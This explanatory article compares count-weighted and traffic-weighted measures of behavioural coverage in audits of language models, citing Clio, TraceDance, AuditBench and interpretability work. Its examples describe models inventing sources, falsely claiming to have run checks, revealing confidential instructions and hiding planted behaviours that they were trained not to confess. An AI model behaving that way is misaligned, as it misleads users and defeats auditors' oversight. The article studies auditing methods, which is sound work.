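# Weighting behaviour clusters equally or by traffic when measuring behavioural coverage

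## What is counted in a behavioural coverage fraction

A behavioural coverage fraction is the share of an AI model's behaviour that some method has found, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The method may be a set of test prompts, a team of people who try to provoke bad answers, or a program that searches through logs. The model is usually a language model in public use, and its behaviour is whatever it does in conversation, such as answering, refusing, inventing a source, or giving way when a user insists. For example, a developer might announce that an audit found 80 per cent of a model's behaviours. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know how the developer divided the behaviour into countable pieces and how much each piece counted.

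An analyst sorts deployment conversations, which are exchanges with real users after the model's release, into behaviour clusters. A behaviour cluster is a group of conversations that a person or another model judges to show the model doing the same kind of thing. The full set of clusters at one chosen level of detail is a taxonomy. A census is a taxonomy built from a sample of real conversations, with each cluster's share of that sample attached. The traffic share of cluster i, written p_i, is the fraction of deployment conversations that fall in it, and the shares sum to 1. The analyst also needs a test of whether the method has identified the behaviour in a cluster, with c_i = 1 if it has and c_i = 0 if it has not. Count-weighted coverage (C_0) gives every cluster the same weight, and frequency-weighted coverage (C_1) weights each cluster by its traffic share.

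The choice of weighting matters a great deal because real usage is uneven. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks on its chat service Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24 per cent of the sampled conversations. A method that found only those ten would cover about 0.3 per cent of the tasks if they were weighted equally, and 24 per cent if they were weighted by traffic.

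### How Clio builds a census

Much of what outsiders know about building a census comes from Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising large numbers of conversations without staff reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline in some detail and includes most of the prompts.

The measurement begins with a random sample, and the sampling method affects the traffic shares. To describe general use, Tamkin and colleagues drew one million conversations from a week in October 2024, so length did not affect a conversation's chance of selection. To compare languages, they drew model outputs instead and then kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations because they contain more outputs. A behaviour typical of long sessions would get a larger traffic share p_i under the second procedure. Both samples excluded business customers, so "traffic" here means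 consumer traffic.

Clio then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, Clio prompts a small language model to answer a fixed question about each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details.

To cluster the answers, an embedding model first turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then places k centre points among the lists, assigns each answer to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The analyst chooses k, and Tamkin and colleagues adjust it to the size of the dataset. They don't publish their values because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed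 as a separate cluster. This precaution is reasonable, and it implies that k helps determine how large a behaviour must be before it is counted separately. They also say that k-means works well on what is "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", with no clean gaps between the groups. If so, the number of clusters depends partly on how finely the analyst chooses to divide the answers, and that number is the denominator of C_0.

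To name a cluster, the system gives a larger model 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. The system then prompts the model to write a short description and a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the two sets.

The analyst also chooses how many clusters each level of the hierarchy should have. To build the hierarchy, Clio gathers the named clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, prompts a model to propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges near-duplicates, assigns every cluster to its best-fitting parent and renames the parents to match their contents. The target number of clusters shrinks by a constant factor at each step up. With n_base clusters at the bottom, n_top at the top and L levels in all, the factor is (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)). For 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the factor is one tenth,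 so the middle level has 100 clusters. Tamkin and colleagues assume these sizes when they estimate the cost of processing 100,000 conversations. An auditor could therefore use 1,000, 100 or 10 as the denominator of the coverage fraction for the same conversations. Going down a level is a refinement, meaning that it replaces a cluster with subclusters that together hold exactly the same conversations.

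On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio placed 94 per cent in the right one of 20 broad categories. On a second synthetic set, about harmful subjects, the figure was 84 per cent. When reviewers checked base clusters by hand, an average of 3 per cent of the conversations in each did not clearly belong. Errors of this size shift the traffic shares a little. Duplication matters more for counting, because several clusters may describe the same behaviour, according to a footnote in the paper. A behaviour split across two clusters counts twice under equal weights, whereas under traffic weights the two clusters divide a single share between them.

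Finally, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and another prompted model removes clusters whose descriptions might identify someone. Anthropic lifts both restrictions for its own safety investigations, so its internal results can contain rare clusters that its published results lack. This gap may grow, because Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The appendix covers a pilot that gave outside researchers results from the same system, now called Anthropic Insights.

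The pilot also gives a rare example of one set of clusters measured under both weights. Anthropic's staff reviewed the output before handing it over and removed or redacted some of it. For the Stanford group, this affected 1.9 per cent of the clusters, which accounted for 4.28 per cent of the conversations. For METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, the figures were 1.8 and 2.96 per cent. The affected clusters were larger than average, more than twice as large in Stanford's case, so the share of clusters alone would have understated the share of traffic affected. These figures measure how much material was held back rather than how much any method found, but coverage under the two weights is calculated in the same way.

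### Topics of use and things the model does

Clio has mostly clustered topics so far. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's account for general readers, uses the term "topic clusters", and the main results are based on facets that describe what the user requested or what task the model had to perform. Within a cluster of requests to debug code, the model may have fixed the bug, claimed that the tests now pass without having run anything, or disabled the failing test. A method could cover every topic and still miss all of these differences, so counting topics is a poor substitute for counting behaviours.

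Researchers can write facets for the assistant's conduct as well as for topics, such as whether it pushed back on the user or how often it corrected itself. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) come closest to a large-scale census of conduct in *Values in the Wild*. They took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week of February 2025, kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement and not just facts, and had a model list the values that each response expressed, such as "transparency" or "harm prevention". They grouped the resulting 3,307 distinct values into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5.

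One difficulty when the facet concerns conduct is that categories overlap. A conversation usually has one main task, but Huang and colleagues found an average of four values per conversation, with "helpfulness" in 23.4 per cent of conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9 per cent. Shares of this kind add up to roughly 400 per cent. To use them as the p_i of a coverage fraction, the analyst has to either assign each conversation to one dominant value or count mentions of values instead of conversations. These two methods will generally give different shares.

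The other difficulty is that a model required to name a behaviour will do so even when nothing notable happened. Anthropic warns its research partners that if a facet requires a problem for every conversation, the model will report one, however trivial, and recommends an explicit "nothing notable" option. The advice is sound, but if most conversations are ordinary, "nothing notable" becomes a very large cluster, and someone must decide whether a method should get credit for finding it. Under traffic weights, that decision could determine most of the score.

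The same issues arise with agents, whose records are richer. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages, and a trace is the log of its instructions, tool calls and results. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns undesirable behaviours in traces into tests for other models. The researchers collected 252,557 sessions over six weeks from two agent products, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for general tool use, and set aside 10,000 sessions from each for discovering behaviours. A fast, cheap model extracted anything that looked undesirable from these reserved sessions, along with the evidence for it, and a stronger model grouped equivalent findings into candidate families. The researchers then selected by hand the families that recurred and whose occurrences they could locate from observable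 events in a trace, and kept 28 for evaluation.

Thirteen of these families concern the choice of an action, such as calling a command that does not exist. Ten concern the response to a failure, such as retrying the same call unchanged, and five concern claims about finished work, such as reporting that tests passed when no test ran. All of them describe conduct. Min and colleagues separately clustered the sessions' subject areas and task types, following Clio and using k = 20 for each, so their paper contains both a topic taxonomy and a behaviour taxonomy.

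The 28 families leave out ordinary and good behaviour, as well as any bad behaviour that happened only once or that leaves no signal a program can search for. One could compute count-weighted coverage over them, but it would be coverage of a hand-picked list of searchable faults. Frequency-weighted coverage would need each family's share of traffic, which the paper does not give. The paper does report how often nine models responded well at the recorded decision points, but Min and colleagues caution that these pass rates do not measure how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

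### Present in the census, found by the method

"Coverage" has two meanings here. Tamkin and colleagues use it for how well a set of cluster names spans the underlying data, while Min and colleagues use it for how many known cases their search rules retrieve. A taxonomy can span its data well even if a given search method retrieves very little of it, and the reverse can also happen.

Whether the census contains a behaviour depends on the sample and on the clustering. Clio picks up only patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that this makes it unsuitable for rare but consequential events, such as a single example of extreme misuse. The unseen mass is the share of traffic that belongs to clusters absent from the sample. It enters neither the numerator nor the denominator of a fraction computed on the census, so a method can score 100 per cent while the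 model shows behaviours that are in none of the clusters. A determined tester may also provoke a behaviour that no sampled user met, and the fraction does not count it.

Checking whether the method found a behaviour applies only to clusters already on the list. Min and colleagues ran a small check of this kind. Their system searches traces with "anchors", short programs that look for telltale events, and passes only the matches to a model for confirmation. To see what the anchors missed, they had a model read some sessions directly and used the cases confirmed that way as a reference. The anchors retrieved 8 of 8 cases where the agent overwrote a whole file after an editing conflict, 31 of 41 where it ignored an explicit correction, and 42 of 67 where it gave reassurance despite an unresolved problem. The misses had a pattern; for example, the reassurance anchor looked for a recent tool error,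 so it missed problems that the user had pointed out in words.

All of those cases were present in the traces, so the shortfall is due entirely to the method. As Min and colleagues point out, the rates are also relative to the few hundred sessions the model read, so they do not measure recall over the whole collection.

The coverage fraction also depends on the definition of "found". In the same data, the anchors found all three behaviours if one retrieved case is enough to set c_i = 1, two if the rule requires 70 per cent of the known cases, and only one if it requires 80 per cent. Deciding what counts as a case is also uncertain. When two people independently reviewed 100 of the system's instances, both confirmed the requested behaviour in 84. A coverage fraction reduces all this to a one or a zero for each behaviour, so the threshold should be reported with the result.

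### A ten-cluster example

The behaviours and shares in the census below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose an analyst has assigned each conversation to exactly one cluster, based on the most notable thing the model did in it.

| Cluster | What the model does (invented) | Traffic share, % | Running total, % | Expected number in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
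| 1 | Carries out the request as put | 40 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 2 | Answers and adds advice nobody asked for | 25 | 65 | 2,500 |
| 3 | Asks a clarifying question first | 15 | 80 | 1,500 |
| 4 | Endorses the user's stated opinion | 10 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Declines the request | 5 | 95 | 500 |
| 6 | Invents a fact or a source | 3 | 98 | 300 |
| 7 | Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 1.5 | 99.5 | 150 |
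| 8 | Claims to have run a check that it did not run | 0.4 | 99.9 | 40 |
| 9 | Reveals confidential instructions | 0.09 | 99.99 | 9 |
| 10 | Gives dangerous help after first refusing | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

The first four clusters hold 90 per cent of the traffic, and the last three together hold half of one per cent. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, the analyst would expect only one from cluster 10, and a cluster that small would be left off the published list under a privacy minimum like Clio's. The table's invented tail of rare clusters is short compared with a real one. Three quarters of the values that Huang and colleagues catalogued each occurred less than 0.04 per cent of the time, and only cluster 10 in the table is that rare.

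## Equal weights and traffic weights defined

Take a census with K behaviour clusters, such as the ten-cluster example, and a method that has found some of them. Count-weighted coverage is the number of clusters the method has found divided by the number of clusters:

C_0 = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_K) / K

Frequency-weighted coverage adds up the traffic shares of the clusters the method has found:

C_1 = p_1·c_1 + p_2·c_2 + … + p_K·c_K

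This sum needs no denominator because the shares add up to 1. If every cluster had the same share, 1/K, the two formulas would give the same number.

The fraction C_0 is the chance that the method has found a cluster picked uniformly at random, and C_1 is the chance that it has found the cluster containing a conversation picked at random from the deployment traffic.

C_1 counts all the traffic in a found cluster as covered, even if the method misses many of the conversations there, so it can overstate the chance of catching a random conversation. To measure that chance, an analyst can replace c_i with s_i, the proportion of the cluster's conversations that the method catches. For the reassurance anchor that Min and colleagues checked, s_i would be about 0.63. Both formulas work the same way with s_i.

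### Two methods that change places

In the invented census, suppose method A finds the four most common clusters, which are plain compliance, unrequested advice, clarifying questions and agreement with the user. Method B finds the other six, from refusals down to dangerous help. Method B might be used by a team that reports only behaviour that seems to depart from ordinary service.

Method A found four of the ten clusters, so its C_0 is 40 per cent. Its C_1 is 40 + 25 + 15 + 10 = 90 per cent. Method B has a C_0 of 60 per cent and a C_1 of 5 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 10 per cent. B is ahead by 20 points under equal weights and behind by 80 points under traffic weights, although the census and the clusters each method found are the same in both cases.

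Either fraction is a poor guide to the other. A method that finds any four of the ten clusters has a C_0 of 40 per cent, but its C_1 could be as low as 2 per cent (clusters 7 to 10) or as high as 90 per cent (the four most common clusters). A C_1 of exactly 90 per cent can arise in two ways in this census. The method may have found only the four most common clusters, giving a C_0 of 40 per cent, or every cluster except cluster 4, giving a C_0 of 90 per cent.

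The two fractions also give teams different incentives. Finding one more cluster always adds 10 points to C_0. For method A, finding cluster 5 would add 5 points to C_1, and finding cluster 10 would add a hundredth of a point. A team judged on C_1 therefore has almost no reason to look for cluster 10, while a team judged on C_0 has a reason to look for whichever missing cluster is easiest to find. The team's C_0 can also rise or fall when the analyst splits a cluster in two, even if the team has found nothing new.

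### Where the gap comes from

A short derivation shows what determines the difference between the fractions. The covariance of two quantities across the clusters is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. For traffic share and found status:

- the average of p_i is 1/K, because the shares sum to 1;
- the average of c_i is C_0;
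- the average of p_i·c_i is C_1/K.

So Cov(p, c) = C_1/K − C_0/K, and multiplying by K gives

C_1 − C_0 = K · Cov(p, c)

For method A, the average product is 0.09 and the product of the averages is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The covariance is therefore 0.05, and multiplying it by ten gives the 50-point gap. For method B, the covariance is −0.05 and the gap is −50 points.

Because c_i is either one or zero, the identity has another form that is easier to interpret:

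C_1 − C_0 = K · C_0 · (1 − C_0) · (average share of found clusters − average share of missed clusters)

The clusters Method A found average 22.5 per cent of traffic each, and those it missed average about 1.7 per cent. The gap is positive whenever the average found cluster is larger than the average missed one. A method can find the most common cluster and still have a negative gap. For example, a method that found cluster 1 and clusters 5 to 10 would score 70 per cent on C_0 but only 50 per cent on C_1, because the three clusters it missed are large.

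Any method that works by looking at ordinary traffic should produce a positive gap. Suppose a person reads n random conversations and recognises every behaviour that turns up. The chance of seeing cluster i at least once is 1 − (1 − p_i)^n, which rises with p_i. With 100 conversations from the invented census, that chance is above 99.9 per cent for cluster 4, about 33 per cent for cluster 8 and 1 per cent for cluster 10. The expected C_1 is then 99.1 per cent, but the expected C_0 is only 71.5 per cent, which means the reader misses nearly three of the ten clusters on average.

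A negative gap, like method B's, occurs only when someone deliberately looks for rare behaviours but leaves common ones off the list, either because they seem too dull to record or because the method cannot represent them.

### A family of weightings

Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest, because a few species account for most of the trees and many species are rare. Chao, Kubota and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages*, put both weightings into one formula. In the notation used here, with clusters in place of species and conversations in place of individual plants or animals, it is

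C_q = (p_1^q·c_1 + … + p_K^q·c_K) / (p_1^q + … + p_K^q)

The number q can be zero or positive, and a larger q gives common clusters more weight. At q = 0 every p_i^q equals 1, so the formula reduces to C_0. At q = 1 the denominator is 1, so it reduces to C_1. Chao and colleagues trace the q = 1 case to Alan Turing, who devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War and later let the statistician I. J. Good publish it.

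They also describe the weights for a single individual, which here is a conversation. If a cluster has weight p^q, each conversation in it has a weight proportional to p^(q−1). Under C_1, every conversation therefore counts the same. Under C_0, a conversation counts in inverse proportion to the size of its cluster, so one conversation from cluster 10 of the invented census counts as much as 4,000 from cluster 1. Equal weighting, which people sometimes call neutral, is neutral only between clusters. It strongly favours conversations from rare clusters, just as traffic weighting strongly favours common clusters.

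| q | Method A, % | Method B, % | Weight of one cluster-10 conversation relative to one from cluster 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 74.7 | 25.3 | about 63 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 1.4 | 1/4,000 |

At q = 0.5 each cluster's weight is the square root of its share, and Method A's four clusters hold 1.836 of the total weight of 2.459, or 74.7 per cent. At q = 2 each weight is the square of the share, and cluster 1 alone holds more than 60 per cent of the total. Method B leads only when q is below about 0.11, where the weights are nearly equal.

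Chao and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve from q = 0 to q = 2 instead of choosing one value, and they find that it usually changes little beyond 2. The covariance identity extends to this curve: its slope at any q is the covariance between c_i and the logarithm of p_i, computed with the weights for that q. The curve therefore rises wherever the method covers common clusters better. It is a good check on whether a ranking depends on the weighting. Values at q between 0 and 1 are harder to use as headline figures than C_0 and C_1, which correspond to questions people ask, because nobody draws conversations with chances proportional to the square root of a cluster's size.

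Chao and colleagues developed their formula for species surveys, a narrower case than an audit. In a survey, a species is "detected" if at least one individual appears in the sample. The full number of species is unknown, so they also supply estimators. In an audit, the analyst first fixes the list of clusters and then checks which ones a separate method found, but the same weights apply without change.

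Chazdon, Norden and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring recovery of tree diversity during tropical forest restoration*, give a real example of this gap. Every year for 12 to 20 years, they tagged and identified every tree with a trunk at least 5 centimetres thick in eight one-hectare plots in Costa Rica. The surveys recorded about 80 per cent of the estimated number of species in the two old-growth plots, and a lower average percentage in the six regrowing plots. When species were weighted by their number of individuals, the figure exceeded 95 per cent in nearly every yearly survey, and at q = 2 it was close to complete. The gap was therefore at least about 15 points, and probably more, because Chazdon and colleagues treat their species figure as an upper bound. As in the reading example, the gap arises because a one-hectare survey is very unlikely to miss a common species, but the plot may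 easily contain no trees of a rare one. Chazdon and colleagues consider the missing species important to restoration because rare species indicate conservation value.

### Macro- and micro-averages

People who evaluate classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, have long used the same two weightings under the names macro-average and micro-average. Both can be applied to recall, the proportion of a class's true members that the classifier labels correctly. A macro-average is the plain mean of the recall for each class. A micro-average pools all the items and computes one proportion, so larger classes count for more. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of 900 ordinary messages and 20 per cent of 100 threatening ones. Its macro-averaged recall is (95 + 20)/2 = 57.5 per cent, while its micro-averaged recall is (855 + 20)/1,000 = 87.5 per cent.

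C_0 is a macro-average of recall and C_1 a micro-average, both with each cluster's recall rounded to one or zero. Replacing c_i with s_i makes them exactly macro- and micro-averaged recall. This correspondence does not hold for every classifier score. Pooled precision, for example, weights each class by how often the classifier predicts it, which may differ from how often the class occurs.

A close parallel comes from testing search engines that fetch documents for a language model. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) sorted about 3,600 medical documents into 326 topic clusters and checked which clusters a standard set of 323 test queries reached. Twenty-six clusters held 17.3 per cent of the documents but received only 1.1 per cent of the queries. One of them, on immune cells, contained 122 documents and received a single query. Search quality tended to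 be worse in neglected clusters like these, so the overall average, which counts every query once, was too high.

Klearman and colleagues write overall performance as a sum of cluster averages multiplied by cluster shares, which is the form of C_1. They then derive the error that wrong shares cause. In terms of coverage, if the census gives a share p̂_i where the true share is p_i, the error in C_1 is the sum of (p̂_i − p_i)·c_i. A mistake therefore changes C_1 only when it moves traffic between found and missed clusters. If the census confuses clusters 1 and 2, method A keeps its 90 per cent because it has found both. If 5 points of traffic from cluster 5 are assigned to cluster 1, A's score rises to 95. C_0 has no such error as long as the list of clusters stays the same.

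Klearman and colleagues prefer to report each cluster's average separately, or a summary such as the median across clusters, because the mix of real queries is often unknown. This is good advice for a new search engine with no users, but less so for a chat service whose operator can measure the mix. The operator would need to measure it again when usage changes, because a new product or a new group of users can alter C_1 even if the model and the audit stay the same.

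### Planted behaviours in AuditBench

Audits of language models mostly use equal weights, often because no other weights are available. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of models with known hidden behaviours, to compare tools for finding those behaviours. They wrote descriptions of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each one into an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in four ways, which gave 56 models. The model learned the behaviour either from sample conversations that demonstrated it or from documents that described it, and then went through one of two further rounds of training that taught it not to confess.

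The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model until it had written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on every target with each of 13 sets of tools. Each behaviour accounts for 64 of the 896 runs with a given set, so the pooled success rate equals the plain average over the 14 behaviours. The measure is count-weighted, with a graded s_i instead of a yes or no.

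The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with only an ordinary chat interface, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool has a helper model write up to 100 varied openings of a text, lets the target continue them outside the usual chat format, and gives the auditor all the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. Tools that read or alter the target's internal state did less well, and one that was supposed to make the target more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent.

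A graded average can hide very different patterns. An auditor that always found five of the 14 behaviours and never found the others would score 35.7 per cent, and so would one that found each behaviour in slightly more than a third of runs. The average also weights the training methods equally, so the choice of methods affects the score too. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall figure was 58.0 per cent, so it must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the other two groups. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which training method best resembles how a future model might acquire an unwanted behaviour, and they recommend testing tools on several.

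C_1 cannot be calculated for AuditBench, because nobody uses its 56 models and the behaviours have no traffic shares. Some results suggest that its basic auditor would have a positive gap if people used the models. Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion appear in ordinary replies, and the auditor reliably identified them by chatting. It rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. However, the auditor also succeeded in 60 of 64 runs against a model that withholds information when a user might harm animals, even though that subject is uncommon in everyday conversation.

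Two of the behaviours, animal welfare and deferring to users who are wrong, show how much the choice of weights could change the result. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the chat-only auditor with one that could also read reports from Petri, an open-source program that stages test conversations. On animal welfare, the chat-only auditor succeeded in 60 of 64 runs and the auditor with Petri in 37. On deference, they succeeded in 17 and 41. With equal weights the two are almost level, at 77 and 78 successes in 128 runs. Suppose, for illustration, that deference were nine times as common in deployment as the animal-welfare behaviour. The weighted success rates would then be 33 per cent for the chat-only auditor and 63 per cent for the one with Petri. If the animal-welfare behaviour were nine times as common instead, the rates would be 87 and 58 per cent. Across all 14 behaviours, the chat-only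 auditor is ahead by 35.5 to 30.9 per cent, but it is not known whether it would still be ahead with realistic weights.

These figures come from a second round of experiments. Because of a bug in some of the original training data, certain models had learned to write the user's next message as well as their own. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments, so early versions of the paper may contain different numbers. They also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the behaviours, which may give those tools a slight advantage. They warn that behaviours implanted by such narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that arise on their own.

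### A share of prompts

Some published fractions use neither weighting. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or rhyming. An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others between one prompt and the model's next word. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named the capitals of other states.

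Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", but add that the proportion is hard to quantify. Each prompt counts once, so each kind of behaviour is weighted by how many prompts of that kind the researchers happened to try. The quarter would estimate a traffic-weighted fraction if they had drawn the prompts at random from deployment, and would be a count-weighted fraction if they had taken one prompt from every cluster of a census. They did neither, and they describe the cases in the paper as a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools.

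The choice of prompts could greatly change a method's measured success rate, even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose a method could explain every conversation in clusters 1 and 2 of the invented census and none elsewhere. It would succeed on 65 per cent of prompts drawn from traffic and on 20 per cent of prompts drawn one per cluster. A researcher curious about odd behaviour, who took nine prompts in ten from the other eight clusters, would report 10 per cent.

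The numerator is also imprecise, because Lindsey and colleagues judge for themselves what counts as a "satisfying insight". Even in successful cases, they say, the graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the model is understood. They think that using the method to look for problems and finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

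Later work has focused on making the graphs easier to produce and read. The open-source program *Circuit-tracer* now computes them, and the website Neuronpedia displays them for selected models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related features automatically, which Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model scores each graph from 1 to 10 on five dimensions, including hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. Automatic scoring would make it practical to evaluate the large random sample of prompts that a traffic-weighted figure needs. However, these scores rate how interesting a graph is, and an uninteresting graph may still explain an answer well.

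### Common concepts and the features of a dictionary

An older result from the same line of research shows why the gap between the fractions is so often positive. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and the researchers asked how completely each one covered the concepts the model had learned.

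To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five features that responded most strongly to the last token. A model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person decided whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Each borough counts once, so the 60 per cent is a count-weighted fraction.

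Templeton and colleagues then looked at which concepts had features. They took between 100 and 200 examples from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. Elements with many mentions almost always had a feature, and those with few or none did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. They called a feature live if it responded to at least one token in a sample of 10 million. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was consistently a little below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept had an even chance if it appeared roughly once in 12 million tokens.

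In all four categories, p and c in the covariance identity rose together, so weighting each concept by its frequency would have given a higher figure than counting concepts, possibly a much higher one. Templeton and colleagues mention, as a speculation, Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common. If a million concepts followed that law exactly and a dictionary contained the 10,000 most common, it would cover 1 per cent of the concepts by count and 68 per cent by frequency.

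The finding has limits. Searching for names produces some false matches, such as "lead" used as a verb. The dictionary may also lack a feature for a concept but still capture it through a combination of broader features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. Finally, the dictionary and the model were trained on very similar text, so the experiment could not establish which training text's frequencies mattered.

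Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer an explanation based on the training objective. In the simplest version of their model, a concept is either present or absent in each piece of data, and p_i is the fraction of the data in which concept i is present. Each absent feature costs the dictionary p_i in error. Learning the feature reduces that cost to λ·p_i, where λ is a penalty for using features at all. The total error is then

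sum of p_i − (1 − λ) · sum of p_i·c_i

The last sum is frequency-weighted coverage, except that the p_i don't have to add up to 1, because one piece of data can contain several concepts. Training that reduces the error therefore increases frequency-weighted coverage, and the best use of N slots is to learn the N most common concepts.

Even that order may not hold for concepts that vary continuously. A dictionary can keep reducing its error by dividing one common range of values into finer and finer steps, which use up slots that could have gone to rare concepts. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues where the most common concept behaved this way, a dictionary with 100 million slots captured only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem, and some of their experiments on artificial data suggest that the benefit of finer steps can run out early.

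Frequency may also affect how stable a finding is. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should prioritise consistency, reports that a feature's frequency affects how consistently dictionaries recover it. If so, c_i for some concepts depends partly on the training run, and it would be better to repeat the run and use the proportion of successes, as in AuditBench.

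## What splitting does when subclusters inherit their parent's status

An analyst may split clusters after an audit is over, perhaps because a reviewer wants more detail or because the developer has moved from the 100-cluster level of a Clio hierarchy to the 1,000-cluster level. Someone must then decide which of the new subclusters the method found. The easiest rule is inherited status, under which every subcluster keeps its parent's label. If the method found flattery, it gets credit for flattery about essays, flattery about business plans and every other subcluster of flattery.

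The inheritance rule is crude, because a method that found one variety of a behaviour may not have found another. It is useful here because it keeps the model, the traffic and the method's findings fixed, so any change in a coverage fraction comes from how the analyst drew the clusters.

### Why the traffic-weighted fraction stays put

Suppose cluster i becomes r_i subclusters, with r_i = 1 if the analyst leaves it whole. Write p_ij for the traffic share of subcluster j. A refinement keeps exactly the same conversations, so the subclusters' shares add up to the parent's share p_i. Under inherited status they all have the parent's label c_i, and together they contribute

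p_i1·c_i + p_i2·c_i + … = (p_i1 + p_i2 + …)·c_i = p_i·c_i

to C_1. The parent contributed the same amount before the split. This holds for every cluster, so C_1 keeps its value however many clusters the analyst splits and however unequal the pieces are. The result also follows from reading C_1 as the chance that a random conversation lies in a found cluster, because giving the conversation's group a narrower name does not alter whether the method found it.

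The proof requires every conversation to stay on the list. Cluster 8 of the invented census, where the model claims to have run a check, would have about 40 conversations in a sample of 10,000. If the analyst split it into ten, each piece would have about four, and a privacy minimum like Clio's could remove them all. Method B found that cluster, so its C_1 would then fall by 0.4 points. The shortened list is no longer a refinement, so the analyst should calculate C_1 before applying the minimum.

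### How far the count-weighted fraction can move

After the split there are r_1 + … + r_K clusters, and the method has found r_1·c_1 + … + r_K·c_K of them. The new C_0 is the second sum divided by the first. Dividing both by K turns them into averages, and the average of r_i·c_i equals Cov(c, r) + C_0 · mean(r), by the definition of covariance. Therefore

new C_0 = C_0 + Cov(c, r) / mean(r)

The score rises if the analyst splits found clusters more finely than missed ones, and falls if the analyst does the opposite.

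Method A found the four most common clusters of the invented census. If the analyst splits cluster 1, plain compliance, into ten parts, the mean of r_i is 1.9 and the covariance is 0.54. A's C_0 rises by 28.4 points, from 40 per cent to 13/19, or 68.4 per cent. If the analyst instead splits cluster 6, invented facts and sources, which A missed, the covariance is −0.36 and C_0 falls to 4/19, or 21.1 per cent. C_1 is 90 per cent in both cases. Cluster 1 has 40 per cent of the traffic and cluster 6 has 3 per cent, but these shares do not affect C_0 in either case.

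Method B found exactly the clusters that A missed. B led A by 60 to 40 per cent before the split of cluster 1 and trails by 31.6 to 68.4 per cent after it. Splitting cluster 1 into only four would also put A ahead, with 7 of 13 clusters against B's 6. An analyst with no wish to help A could easily divide plain compliance into four kinds, for example replies that finish the task at once, finish it in stages, add a summary or open with an apology.

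The same result looks simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of found clusters for each missed one:

new odds = old odds × (average r of found clusters / average r of missed clusters)

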